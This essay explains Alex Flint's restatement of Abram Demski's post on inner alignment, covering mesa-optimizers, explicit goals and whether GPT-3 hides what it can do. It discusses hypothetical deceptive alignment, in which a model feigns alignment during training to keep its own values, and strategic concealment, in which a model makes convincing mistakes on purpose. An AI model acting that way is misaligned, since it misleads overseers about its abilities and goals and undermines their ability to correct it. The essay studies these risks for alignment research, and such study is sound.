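# Alex Flint's "Parsing Abram on Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles"

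## The two posts, mesa-optimizers, and the difference between search and control

"Parsing Abram on Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles" is a short 2021 post by Alex Flint, an independent AI alignment researcher. In it, Flint restates in simpler terms Abram Demski's "Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles," a post from the same year. Demski was then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies how to make advanced AI systems do what people want, a problem known as alignment. Both posts concern one part of that problem, which is that a system trained by rewarding good scores on a task may steer toward a goal that nobody chose.

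Demski published his post on 20 April 2021, according to the archive on GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to the forum LessWrong. Flint's followed later that year on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong's sister site for alignment research.

Demski starts from a complaint about definitions. Researchers had given "inner optimizer", "deception" and some related terms meanings that struck him as "stronger than necessary". More than vocabulary hangs on this. A strong definition picks out few systems, and if systems that meet only a weaker one can do similar damage, then safety methods have to cover those as well. Demski announces three claims that he expects readers to dispute:

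- The most useful definition of a "mesa-optimizer", roughly a trained system that is itself an optimizer, does not require explicit search, although the standard definition does.
- Success at aligning narrowly superhuman models might be bad news. The phrase comes from a proposal by the researcher Ajeya Cotra to work on making models such as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, more useful to people.
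- Some versions of the lottery ticket hypothesis, a theory about why large neural networks train well, seem to imply that a network already contains deceptive agents before training starts.

Cotra's proposal was recent at the time. On 1 April, MIRI (2021) had pointed its readers to detailed comments on it by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger, both of MIRI. Many of the terms that Demski wants to define more loosely come from Hubinger's work. Demski also apologised for possibly having put too much into one post, which may explain why Flint thought a restatement was worth writing.

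Flint's post has five parts: mesa-optimizers in general; mesa-searchers compared with mesa-controllers; compression, explicit goals, consistency and power; whether GPT-3 is deceptive, and how that connects to Cotra's proposal; and the lottery ticket hypothesis. The first two parts are background from older texts, and Flint begins discussing the content of *Gradations* only in the part on compression. The post opens with a warning that it gives Flint's "highly imperfect understanding" of thinking by "Abram, Evan, John, and others", meaning Demski, Hubinger and John Wentworth, another alignment researcher. Flint rarely disagrees with Demski openly, and their texts differ mostly because Flint chose different words or left something out.

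### The 2019 definition

A *policy* is a rule, such as a trained neural network, that turns observations into actions or outputs. Engineers train the network rather than writing the rule by hand. They choose a score to represent success at the task, and a training process, usually some form of gradient descent, adjusts the network's weights until the score is good. In effect, training searches through possible policies for one that scores well.

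*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) named this training process the *base optimizer* and asked what happens if the policy it finds is also an optimizer. The paper called such a policy a *mesa-optimizer*, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta" because the policy is one level below the base optimizer rather than one level above. Under the paper's strict definition, an optimizer must search internally through a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents.

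Both requirements concern the algorithm inside the system, and outward behaviour is not enough to tell whether a system meets them. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it runs no algorithm; the optimizer is the person who searched through possible designs and chose the cap. A network that classifies images has low error because training optimized it for low error, and in general it does no optimizing of its own. A network that predicted the results of several plans and picked the plan with the best predicted result would be a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues had to use TreeQN as their example, a game-playing system whose designers built a tree search into it, and they conjecture that a sufficiently expressive network could learn something similar without a built-in search. They also warn that the mesa-optimizer is the network itself, running a certain kind of algorithm, and not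 a small agent inside the network.

With two optimizers there are two objectives, and a mismatch can arise in two places. *Outer alignment* is the problem of choosing a training objective that matches what people want. *Inner alignment* is the problem of making the trained policy's goal match the training objective. The paper's toy example of inner alignment is an agent that learns to navigate mazes and earns a reward for reaching a door. Every door in training is red, so an agent whose goal is to reach something red scores exactly as well as one whose goal is to reach a door. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may still navigate skillfully, but to the red objects instead of a door.

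Hubinger and colleagues insisted on search because they were worried about optimization toward a coherent but unsafe objective, and they assumed that search provides enough structure to make coherent objectives likely. In a footnote, they grant that it is unclear whether search is necessary or even sufficient for this. Two years later, Demski, whom they thank for feedback on earlier versions of their paper, took up the question of necessity in his claim about definitions.

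### The robot vacuum

Flint explains the idea with a household example that does not appear in Demski's post. Engineers who want a robot vacuum cleaner search over policies that take in the robot's sensor readings and control its motors, scoring each policy by how effectively it vacuums the floor. They hope to find an efficient pattern of movement. But a thorough enough search over a rich enough space of policies could turn up one that builds an internal model of the house and its inhabitants, then chooses whichever actions it predicts will accomplish an objective. If the model is good enough, the policy might reach its objective by subtly dissuading people from bringing messy food into carpeted areas. The engineers, who were looking for a way to control some motors, would then have a policy with a much more general influence over the household.

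Flint draws two questions from the story: whether the internal goal is really the goal of cleaning the floor, and how much capacity the robot has to influence the future. The business with the food illustrates the question about influence. It is a poor illustration of the question about goals, because a policy that keeps crumbs off the carpet may have exactly the goal it was meant to have. If the engineers scored policies by how clean the floor stayed, inner alignment has succeeded in this robot, and the fault lies in a score that left out everything else people care about in their homes. That is an outer alignment failure. It also fits a danger that Hubinger and colleagues list separately from inner alignment under the name "unintended optimization", where a system runs a powerful optimization procedure that its programmers never meant it to have and takes extreme actions outside its intended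 scope. (If the engineers counted the dirt collected instead, keeping food off the carpet would cost the policy points, and the diagnosis changes. Flint does not specify the score that closely.)

An inner alignment failure in the same robot would look more like the red doors. Suppose all the training houses had pale floors, on which dirt shows as dark patches, and training produced a policy whose goal is to remove dark patches. In a house with a black rug, the robot works on the rug for hours and ignores the flour on the kitchen tiles. Here the goal itself is wrong, though the result is less sinister than a machine that manages its owners' eating habits.

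Flint concludes from the example that we should avoid "unwittingly deploying" mesa-optimizers. Flint suggests that engineers could either develop a detector and check the policies that the search finds, or develop a training process that does not produce mesa-optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues had also left open the option of letting mesa-optimizers arise and finding a reliable way to align them. They thought it might be possible to prevent mesa-optimizers altogether, but that if nobody can do so reliably, safety will require solving both inner and outer alignment. Flint's two remedies therefore address only part of inner alignment, the problem named in the post's title. They work best if policies can be useful without internal optimization. If hard tasks require planning, a detector will flag many of the policies that engineers most want to use, and someone will still have to find out what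 those policies optimize for.

### Searchers and controllers

Detecting mesa-optimizers, or training a system to avoid them, requires a description of what they are. A tool built to the 2019 definition would look for internal search, but Demski had argued in an earlier post that this might miss part of the danger. That post arose from a debate over reinforcement-learning agents that kept improving at a task after their weights had stopped changing. Something inside those networks seemed to be learning, but nobody had shown that it was searching, and simple heuristics that nudge the world in the right direction might have explained the results equally well.

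So Demski split the concept of a mesa-optimizer in two, and he repeats the split in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*. A *mesa-searcher* runs an internal optimization algorithm, such as a planning algorithm, to help it achieve an objective. This is what the 2019 paper called a mesa-optimizer. A *mesa-controller* is any policy that effectively steers toward an objective, whether or not it searches. Mesa-controllers include strategies that work like a thermostat and strategies that have memorized a number of effective interventions.

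Flint illustrates this with a thermostat, which reliably brings a room to a set temperature without considering the actions open to it, predicting where each would lead and choosing the best. (Engineers design thermostats rather than finding them through training, so a thermostat is a "mesa"-controller only by analogy.) Flint then returns to the vacuum cleaner. The search over policies might find one that never compares plans but still pushes the household toward some target state, much as the thermostat pushes the temperature. Its influence could surprise the engineers just as a planner's could, so Flint suggests broadening the aim from avoiding mesa-searchers to avoiding mesa-controllers.

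Flint calls searchers a special case of controllers. This follows from Demski's definitions, which classify a policy as a controller by what it achieves and as a searcher by how it works. A policy that finds good plans by search and carries them out is therefore also a controller. A searcher that always settled on useless plans would steer nothing and so would not be a controller, but few people would worry about such a policy.

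What Flint mostly passes over is why anyone should accept the wider category. Demski argues for it at some length. If a searcher and a controller are equally effective, they are equally concerning, since the consequences are the same whatever algorithm produced them. If controllers that do not search prove less dangerous, they are an easier case to guard against, and that is no reason to leave them out of the problem. And search has no clear edge. Demski sets out a continuum:

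1. brute-force search over a large space of strategies;
2. heuristic search, which mixes brute force with faster and smarter steps;
3. methods such as binary search or Newton's method, which exploit the structure of a problem but still iterate over possibilities;
4. knowledge-based methods such as calculus, which reach a solution directly with no iteration;
5. decision trees, which do a little computation;
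6. plain lookup tables, which only retrieve stored answers.

Anyone who wants the definition to include search has to say where on this list search stops. Demski proposes including everything on the list instead of choosing a cutoff.

The continuum is a good argument against a sharp boundary, but a weaker argument that the lower end is dangerous. Demski himself asks why a network would memorize highly effective strategies for an objective on which nobody trained it. A searcher with the wrong goal can work out new harmful plans as it goes along, but a lookup table would need each harmful move stored in advance, and nothing in training would cause that. The claim about equal effectiveness is true almost by definition, but it is conditional, and the condition may never be met in situations that training did not cover. Demski replies that realistic policies without search will compress their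 strategies heavily instead of using lookup tables, and that a compressed strategy that performs well on the training examples can generalize wrongly beyond them. The strength of that reply depends on what compression does to a policy's goals, which is where Flint's third part begins.

### What Flint leaves out

Four items in Demski's post have no counterpart in Flint's.

Demski calls it *mesa-learning* when training produces a system that itself learns how to learn, although its designers only wanted it to do a task. He gives the idea a few lines and says he has little to add about it there, so readers of Flint's post don't miss much without it.

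Flint's omission of *myopia* matters more. After Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, pointed out that the term "mesa-controller" covers any highly competent policy, Demski revised the definition to exclude policies that are "totally myopic", because a system that answers each question without regard to what comes after is not steering the world toward any outcome, even if it is misaligned. Demski admits that he does not know which sense of "totally myopic" he wants, but Flint gives the original definition without mentioning that Demski had already revised it.

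Demski also offers *generalizing values poorly* as a working definition of an inner optimizer, meaning a system that competently pursues a different objective in a different context. The red-door agent meets this definition, and we can tell without looking inside the network. Demski thinks this may be the most pragmatic approach, because learning theory already deals extensively with generalization errors.

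Finally, Flint does not give Hubinger's conditions for *deceptive alignment*, the strong sense of "deception". As Demski lists them, there are five:

1. The system contains an inner optimizer.
2. Its objective differs from the training objective.
3. That objective stretches across many iterations of training.
4. It understands the training process and its own place in it.
5. It cooperates with training, behaving as if it were aligned, in order to preserve its own values.

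Demski lists these five conditions so that he can acknowledge also using "deceptive" for "lesser crimes", such as a system having information that its outputs don't reveal. Flint applies the word to both GPT-3 and parts of an untrained network without separating the strict sense from the looser one. Someone who reads only Flint's post therefore cannot see how far a language model that copies the misspellings in its prompt is from meeting all five conditions.

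## The argument from compression to explicit goals to power

Ngo's objection to the wider category implies that "mesa-controller" means little more than "capable". In a comment under Demski's post, Ngo proposed saying "competent policy" instead and adding, where it matters, that some competent policies search, some learn and some do neither. By the end of the comment, Ngo doubted whether "mesa-optimization" identifies an important set of systems.

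In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski excludes totally myopic policies, but a robot vacuum policy that crosses the room now to clean the far corner later is already looking ahead. His continuum of search widens the category, since it doesn't rule out any policy on the basis of its algorithm. The category therefore remains very large and includes most good robot vacuums.

Flint accepts Ngo's objection, since even a benign vacuum pushes the house toward a state in which the floor is clean, but takes a different route out. On Flint's reading of Demski, the policies to avoid are the ones that explicitly represent their objectives. The argument has four steps:

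1. **Optimization leads to compression.** A powerful training process that has to solve complex problems in limited space will select policies that represent their solutions compactly.
2. **Compression could lead to explicit objectives.** One way to be compact is to represent an objective internally, with or without search.
3. **Explicit objectives lead to consistency.** Such a policy might push the world toward its objective from a wide range of starting points.
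4. **Consistency is power.** Goal-directed behaviour across many situations is what engineers should detect or avoid.

The step about compression uses "could" and Flint's explanation of consistency uses "might", so the list is better read as an account of how trouble might arise than as a proof that it will.

### Three vacuums and a moved sofa

Suppose training could produce any of three policies, all of which clean the training houses well. The first plays back a fixed route. The second turns toward wherever its sensor detects the most dirt and backs away from whatever it hits. The third is a planner with a map of the house, a stored goal of having no dirt on the floor, and a routine that searches for a route to that goal. Now suppose the owners move the sofa.

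A robot following the fixed route pushes against the moved sofa and misses the dusty patch where it used to be. Whether training would select such a policy depends on the number of training houses. For one house, a route is a short list of motor commands, about as compact as a policy can get. For a thousand houses, the policy needs a thousand routes and a way to tell the houses apart, which takes more space than almost any general rule. So optimization leads to compression when the task is too varied for separate solutions to fit easily in the space available, which is roughly Flint's condition.

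The dirt-follower carries on as before. It is also the most compressed of the three policies, with a couple of rules that cover any number of houses, and it has no representation of a clean floor. Flint says only that compression "could" produce an explicit objective, so it is no surprise that it produced something else here. The policy's consistency is harder to reconcile with the argument, because it pushes nearly any house toward a clean floor without using a stored goal.

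The planner does well if it updates its map. If it doesn't, it will plan a route through the sofa and do worse here than a rule with no goal. A stored goal therefore produces consistency only when combined with a decent model of the world and some skill at acting on it.

We can test the step from consistency to power with a case where the robot is shut in the hall and the dirt is in the kitchen. The dirt-follower bumps against the door until its battery runs out. The planner, if its model includes people, can make enough noise that somebody opens the door. Both policies can get around furniture, but only the planner has much influence over the household. So consistency amounts to power only if the range of situations includes closed doors and other people's decisions as well as furniture.

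### Consistency without a stored goal

The list gives an argument from explicit objectives to consistency, but using explicit goals as a danger sign also requires the converse. A detector that passes every policy without a stored goal is safe only if every dangerously consistent policy has one. In the paragraph before the list, Flint attributes this claim to Demski, as a hypothesis that such policies "will need explicit internal representations of their objective". Flint leaves it out of the list and gives no argument for it.

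A thermostat with a dial stores its target temperature in the dial's position. Another kind has a fixed metal strip that the manufacturer shaped to bend away from its contact and cut the heating at 20 degrees. If the dial is also set to 20, both thermostats bring the room back to that temperature after someone opens a window for a while. The dial makes the target easier to change, but it doesn't make the thermostat more consistent. If the strip's shape counts as representing 20 degrees, then the dirt-follower's wiring represents a clean floor, every competent policy has an explicit objective, and Ngo's objection applies again. Demski had written in an earlier post, *Selection vs Control*, that a controller need not explicitly represent what it optimizes and that observers may have to infer it.

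Demski's argument in *Gradations* is better than Flint's version of it, and it depends on the word "misaligned", which Flint leaves out. The dirt-follower is consistent because training rewarded each part of its behaviour for removing dirt. That doesn't explain why a policy would consistently pursue a goal that training didn't reward. A policy may pick up one bad habit by generalizing wrongly, but Demski sees little reason to expect a second bad habit that serves the same wrong goal, unless the policy has compressed its strategies around an explicit representation of that goal.

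Neither thermostat is a counterexample to this, because people chose their targets. A robot vacuum with a simple rule of heading for dark patches comes closer, since it would scrub black rugs in every house that had one, with no stored goal. But it would only repeat that one mistake, and would not also try to stop its owners from rolling up the rug. Demski's argument is about this sort of varied behaviour in the service of one wrong end.

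One commenter on Demski's post nevertheless disagreed, arguing that a reinforcement learner might begin with strategies that work in training and then add new ones that fit with them, so that the early strategies build in a goal the system never represents or revises. The commenter also suggested that a central value can turn into "a cloud of interlocking heuristics" with essentially the same effect, as when people want the benefits of acting on a value without being caught holding it. The human example is weak, because a person who disguises a value still has it and presumably uses it to maintain the disguise. The learner is a better example, though it is unclear what would keep its new strategies directed at the old goal in a new kind of situation. The commenter grants that a value in this form may be harder to generalize. But heuristics that covered most of the situations a system meets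 could cause most of the harm an explicit goal would, and someone building a detector would find no single part of the network that stood out as the goal.

### Where Flint and Demski part

Flint reports Demski as suggesting that explicit objectives are what "we really want to avoid", but Demski is more tentative. Explicit representation is one of several definitions of an inner optimizer in his post, and after giving the arguments for it, he adds that they are not enough to displace misaligned mesa-control as "the general thing we're trying to prevent". He thinks the definition could still be more useful in practice, because explicit goals might be what researchers can build a successful theory around. A reader of Flint could reasonably conclude that a policy that steers badly without a stored goal was never the worry, but Demski would still count it as part of the problem.

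Demski also connects explicit goals to deception, one of two dangers that Flint's four steps leave out. If a policy keeps its knowledge of the goal separate from its knowledge of the world, training can raise the policy's score by improving its world knowledge without changing the goal. The policy may then cooperate with training for its own reasons.

The other is that the stored goal is likely to be wrong. A goal is worth storing only if it makes the problem easier, and a goal that merely restates the training objective may not. In the comments, Demski compares this to the extra rewards that engineers give a learning agent for moving toward the square they want it to reach. These rewards help the agent learn, but technically they reward the wrong thing. Without a reason like this to expect a wrong goal, Flint's steps apply just as well to a powerful vacuum whose goal is exactly what its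 owners want.

### Flint's earlier definition of optimization

Flint's phrase about pushing toward an objective from "anywhere within a wide region of configuration space" closely matches his own 2020 essay *The ground of optimization* and is not in Demski's post. In the essay, Flint defines an *optimizing system* as a physical system that tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, despite disturbances along the way.

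Flint's first example is a program that finds the square root of two by starting from a guess *x* and repeatedly stepping downhill on (*x*² − 2)². If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it still arrives at the right answer. Some starting numbers fail, although Flint says any will do. With the step size in the essay's code, a guess of −1 ends up at minus the square root of two, and a guess of 100 diverges to infinity. A satellite does not qualify, because it stays in its new orbit after a nudge.

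The essay compares optimizing systems along three dimensions. *Robustness* is how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb, and how large they can be. *Duality* is how cleanly the system divides into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized. *Retargetability* is whether a microscopic change could give the system a different target. A robot that moves a vase is dualistic and easy to retarget, since changing a few memory cells changes where it takes the vase. A tree is neither, but it is robust enough to grow back after being cut at the base.

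In these terms, the two thermostats are equally robust but differ in retargetability. Flint's 2020 definition therefore allowed for wide basins without a stored goal, and the 2021 list links two properties that the 2020 essay treated separately.

The essay's definition also applies to the whole system of robot, house and people, whereas the list concerns the inside of a policy. That suggests a test that doesn't require access to the network, such as moving the furniture, shutting some doors, and seeing what state the household ends up in. It could detect a dirt-follower or a collection of heuristics as readily as a planner. But it covers only the disturbances somebody thought to try, and finding an explicit goal was appealing because engineers might learn from it how the system would respond to the rest.

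### Does gradient descent favour search?

Flint's first two steps resemble a 2019 argument by Hubinger and colleagues that training favours simple policies, and that a search routine with an objective is a compressed version of all the behaviour it can generate. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a 2022 post, objects that this relies on the wrong kind of simplicity. Search programs are often short, but program length ignores running time. Human programmers like short programs because their own time is expensive, whereas gradient descent works within a fixed budget, for example 50 steps in sequence, 100 million multiply-and-add operations per step and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. The post argues that search uses up computation that could have gone into a better direct policy, so training may well produce "a diffuse bundle of heuristics".

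The author makes an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomized mazes. The argument also allows for thermostat-like policies that compare a reading with a desired value. So even if the argument is right, it removes only search-based policies from Flint's second step and leaves those that store a goal without searching.

Wentworth replied that search does not have to mean evaluating options one by one. For Wentworth, a general search process takes a problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it, and advanced versions work mostly through subproblems and analogies. Part of this disagreement is about the meaning of "search", the kind of dispute Demski hoped to avoid by refusing to draw a line. The rest is the substantive question of whether training produces one general problem-solver or many special tricks.

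*Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a post from a training programme for alignment researchers, favours the view that networks learn tricks. It predicts that networks trained on mazes or chess will not work by applying the same procedure over and over. It adds that more recurrence, where a network runs the same layers repeatedly, would require rethinking this prediction.

### What researchers have found inside networks

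The clearest case of learned planning involves Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network that had learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in planner or an explicit model of the game. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from the network's activations which way the agent would later push a box off each square. The probes' predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets and became more accurate when the network had extra time to compute before its first move.

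The researchers then altered the activations to favour a needlessly long route. The agent walked the long way in 90 to 99 percent of attempts, depending on the layer, and pushed a box the long way in 56 to 81 percent. Random vectors of similar size produced the long route in an average of 4 to 34 percent of attempts.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, analysed a similar network and found its plans in particular channels of its memory. Erasing what 59 of these channels had carried over from earlier moves cut the solve rate by 57.6 percent, while doing the same to the 37 other channels cut it by 10.5 percent. The network extends routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a route meets an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along the route and prunes it. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a mesa-optimizer, which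 seems fair. The sceptics had allowed for one in roughly this setting, a recurrent network playing a game with few shortcuts.

The most useful finding for the dispute over explicit goals is that the agent prefers short routes even though the channels it uses to compare routes do not encode length. In training, it loses 0.1 points for every move. A short route usually wins because it links the box and target sooner, and the researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. So the network represents where the targets are, but its preference for short routes exists only in the timing of its planning, and someone looking for stored goals would miss it.

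The evidence from language models looks more mixed. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave Qwen-3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". Choosing "an" over "a" here depends on having already planned the word "accountant". Only the largest model reliably chose "an" when it was needed. Hanna and Ameisen also found internal features for the planned word, and switching them off made the correct "an" less likely.

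Rhyming couplets were harder. When Hanna and Ameisen steered the larger models toward a new rhyme, the second line ended on it about 40 percent of the time, but the words leading up to it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words had. Hanna and Ameisen describe the models' planning as piecemeal, with different mechanisms for different tasks, much as *Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicted. These models are small by the standards of late 2026, though, and planning improved with size.

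In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) looked directly for goals in a 32-billion-parameter coding model. They gave it prompts that listed two to four subtasks and located 122 attention heads, components that gather information from earlier in the text, whose output encodes the next subtask. Three tokens before the model began to write the code, a readout from these heads matched the coming subtask at least 90 percent of the time. The model repeatedly rereads the prompt and compares the list with the code so far, rather than carrying the goal along as it writes. When the researchers changed what a broader set of 250 heads read in the task description, the model switched to the substituted subtask about 94 percent of the time.

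By most standards that is an explicitly represented goal, but it is the user's goal. The prompt sets it, much as the dial sets the thermostat's target temperature. A detector for explicit objectives would therefore flag this model whenever someone gave it a task. Inner alignment is about a goal that training has left in the weights and that a policy pursues regardless of the prompt. This experiment did not test for such a goal.

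## Whether GPT-3 hides what it knows, and what successful fine-tuning would show

A model that takes its goal from the prompt can also copy the prompt's faults. If a prompt is full of spelling mistakes, GPT-3 will continue it with more, although it is able to spell. Demski uses this example in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* to explain a weaker sense of "deception" than Hubinger's deceptive alignment. In the weaker sense, a system is deceptive if it has *hidden information*, meaning that it knows more than its outputs reveal, even if it has no goal of its own and no understanding of its training.

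Language models do have hidden information in roughly this sense. *Inside-Out* (2025) compared the factual knowledge that three models express with the knowledge encoded inside them. Scores based on the models' internal states ranked answers more accurately than any measure based on their outputs, with an average relative gap of 40 percent. This result doesn't explain why the models fail to express some of what they know.

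### From spelling to reasoning

Flint's stronger version of the worry is that a system would make mistakes on purpose because it expects people to want them. It wouldn't need to make these mistakes, and it could choose convincing ones. Flint thinks it doesn't matter whether the system searches for convincing mistakes or makes them as a by-product of training, because either way people may underestimate a policy and deploy something dangerous.

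Spelling mistakes are shallow, so Flint moves on to reasoning and asks whether GPT-3 will add more subtle reasoning errors to a prompt that contains them, and whether it can write text without them. If both are true, GPT-3 is more powerful than it looks. Flint suggests testing this by *fine-tuning*, which means training the finished model a little further, here with a signal that punishes subtle reasoning errors more directly than the original training did. If a small amount of fine-tuning greatly improved the text, GPT-3 was probably already capable of writing the better text.

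Flint says we do not know the answer to either question. Demski, however, had expected GPT-3 to continue reasoning mistakes "to some extent". For computer code, at least, Demski's guess was right. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (July 2021), Chen and colleagues tested Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on code. They put three solved problems before each new programming task. When the solutions contained subtle bugs, such as counting one step too far, Codex wrote worse code than when they were correct, and the gap was wider for larger models. Telling Codex to write correct code regardless of earlier bugs helped only a little.

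*Inverse Scaling* (2023) classes this result as "unwanted imitation". It notes that larger models still wrote more correct code than smaller ones after buggy examples, but the gap between their performance after buggy and clean examples grew with size. Chen and colleagues doubted that confusion from the bugs explained much of the result, because the public code the model had learned from contains plenty of similar bugs.

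With other kinds of reasoning, the answer depends on how hard the task is. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that Google's Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly, corrupted one step of its written reasoning and made it continue from there. It then gave a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of cases on school mathematics, 22.3 percent on a test of general knowledge and 40.9 percent on harder reasoning tasks. On the hard tasks, though, the wrong step may have misled the model about the problem rather than about what sort of text to write, and the error rates don't distinguish between these explanations.

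### The upvote experiment

Demski's own test has two steps. Researchers would train a model to predict upvotes on question-and-answer sites such as Quora and Stack Exchange, so that it learned to recognise intelligent and helpful answers. They would then fine-tune GPT-3 to write answers that this predictor scores highly. The experiment would fail if GPT-3 merely learned to produce text that fools the predictor, but Demski thought earlier work made that unlikely and expected at least some real improvement. What he would conclude depends on how much:

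| Result of fine-tuning | Demski's conclusion |
|---|---|
| It barely works | GPT-3 was not hiding anything, and was not much like an inner optimizer |
| It works moderately well | GPT-3 had some hidden information |
| It works quite well, giving intelligent and helpful answers | Significant evidence that GPT-3 had a kind of inner optimizer, especially if its answers beat those in the training data |
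| It works exceedingly well, giving a conversation partner at human level or above | GPT-3 was almost certainly a powerful inner optimizer, and nobody knows whether the new system is aligned |

Failed fine-tuning does not by itself show that a model lacks knowledge, because fine-tuning can fail for reasons unrelated to what the model knows. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) planted artificial errors in chains of reasoning and trained models to correct them. The models hardly improved, even on simple tasks, and often repeated a mistake they had just caught. Wu and colleagues blame the difference between artificial errors and the ones models make themselves, and note that reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts has worked better.

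Hidden information also wouldn't by itself show that GPT-3 contains an inner optimizer. Demski thinks a system that knows the good answer but writes the poor one must be using private knowledge to model the people it imitates. That would take a detailed model of the world, but a system can have such a model without having an objective. Answers better than those in the data also don't have to come from knowledge GPT-3 already had in usable form. If a hundred users each get a different part of a question right, a model that learns from the upvotes which parts to combine could give a better answer than any of them.

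### Why success might be bad news

Demski thought of his experiment as a rough version of what Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, had proposed earlier in 2021. Cotra suspected that GPT-3 had absorbed enough about symptoms and remedies to give better health advice than strangers on Reddit. Instead, it plays "a strange improv game" in which it continues the prompt as some random internet user might. Cotra wanted researchers to get the best advice out of such models even when the people supervising the training know less than the model does. One suggested exercise, *sandwiching*, is to fine-tune a model with feedback from experts and then look for a way that non-experts could match the result. (Flint calls this a proposal "to fund work", but Cotra was making a personal case for a type of research and said that Open Philanthropy was very uncertain whether to prioritise it.)

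Cotra hoped that practice on existing models would build tools and know-how, and that serious problems would appear while models were still too weak to cause a catastrophe. Demski also called this "a great experiment", but thought that the greater its success, the worse the news. These views are compatible, because success would mean both that people have a working method and that GPT-3 had abilities nobody had seen, which is worrying if its successors have more. Demski was mainly warning against noticing only the benefit.

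In a comment on Cotra's proposal, Demski said that success would depend on how GPT-3 represents medical knowledge. It might represent the medical truth and then add the errors that a particular kind of writer would make, in which case fine-tuning could remove them. Or it might hold a mix of plausible medical statements, with nothing marking which are true. Then it could learn to give good advice only from an outside source of truth, and the project would be "basically doomed". He guessed that GPT-3 was somewhere in between.

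### What Flint adds and drops

Flint reduces the four outcomes to one, a large improvement from a small amount of fine-tuning. Flint added the word "small", which improves the argument because upvotes carry a lot of information about what makes an answer good. GPT-3 could learn new things from enough of them, but it would have less opportunity to do so in a short run. Chen and colleagues similarly define a model as capable of a task if it can do it after fine-tuning on much less data than its original training used. That is a generous limit, since the original training of such models uses enormous amounts of text. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) has since proposed a formal framework for distinguishing teaching from elicitation, which means drawing out an ability the model already has.

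Flint leaves out several of Demski's caveats, so his conclusion that GPT-3 would turn out "more powerful and more deceptive" reads like a finding about its motives, and the argument looks more alarming than it does in Demski's post. Demski says that hidden information does not by itself imply inner optimization, and still less inner misalignment. He credits Cotra with the example of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. A network trained to label them surely contains more information about images than its labels reveal, and nobody takes this as a sign of scheming. Demski also traces GPT-3's hidden information to outer alignment. OpenAI trained it to imitate human text rather than to give the most useful answers, so the training objective was wrong and GPT-3 may be doing what it was trained to do. He adds that if researchers used a method very different from his, good results might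 be good news after all.

### Predictor or agent

One commenter on Demski's post rejected the spelling example, arguing that GPT-3's goal is prediction, so "It's not a spelling mistake, it's a spelling prediction." The commenter said that training had made GPT-3 a chameleon, and that people who want a good writer should train one. The commenter also thought that rewarding upvotes might produce flattery, and Demski conceded that in an extreme case the fine-tuned model could be more deceptive than the original. The commenter responded to the idea that GPT-3 might "wake up" by saying that it is a predictor and not an agent.

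Demski asked in reply how anyone knew that. The question of inner optimizers is whether a system trained to predict is only trying to predict or has acquired goals of its own, and calling it a predictor assumes an answer. He agreed that misspelling is unsurprising given how GPT-3 was trained, but he was interested in it as indirect evidence about how sophisticated the model's picture of the world is.

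Demski is right that we can't tell what a network has learned from the name of its training task. But a pure predictor would also continue the misspellings, so they are not evidence that GPT-3 is more than a pure predictor.

It helps to separate three things that successful fine-tuning might reveal:

- *Unused ability*: the system could do better than it does.
- *Imitation that depends on the prompt*: the system matches the quality of the text it is given, because in its training data such text usually continues that way.
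- *Strategic concealment*: the system does badly because this serves a goal of its own.

A system may leave an ability unused because it is imitating text or because it is concealing what it can do. Quick improvement under fine-tuning is evidence of unused ability, but it would look much the same under either explanation. Varying the prompt is a better way to distinguish them. Codex wrote better code after good examples than after bad ones, as we would expect from imitation. A system concealing its ability would do badly wherever it stood to gain from doing so, even after prompts that called for excellent work. Neither Demski nor Flint gives an example of that. Their argument supports the claim that GPT-3 has unused ability, with imitation as the likely reason in the spelling case. Flint goes beyond that argument when he describes mistakes that GPT-3 "thinks we want to see".

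### What happened when OpenAI tried it

Within a year of Demski's post, OpenAI had run something close to his experiment. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by people. They then trained a second model to predict which outputs hired contractors would prefer, and used its scores to train GPT-3 further. The initial fine-tuning took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the final stage took 60, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's original training. Measured by computing, this was the small amount of fine-tuning Flint had asked for.

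Contractors preferred the result, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 85 percent of the time. When GPT-3's prompt included examples that put it in an instruction-following mode, the figure fell to 71 percent, so a better prompt could produce part of the improvement that came from fine-tuning. In one published example, a French prompt asked for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 continued with three more requests for stories, which is a reasonable guess about what follows a request on a web page. InstructGPT wrote about the frog, although very little of its fine-tuning data was in languages other than English.

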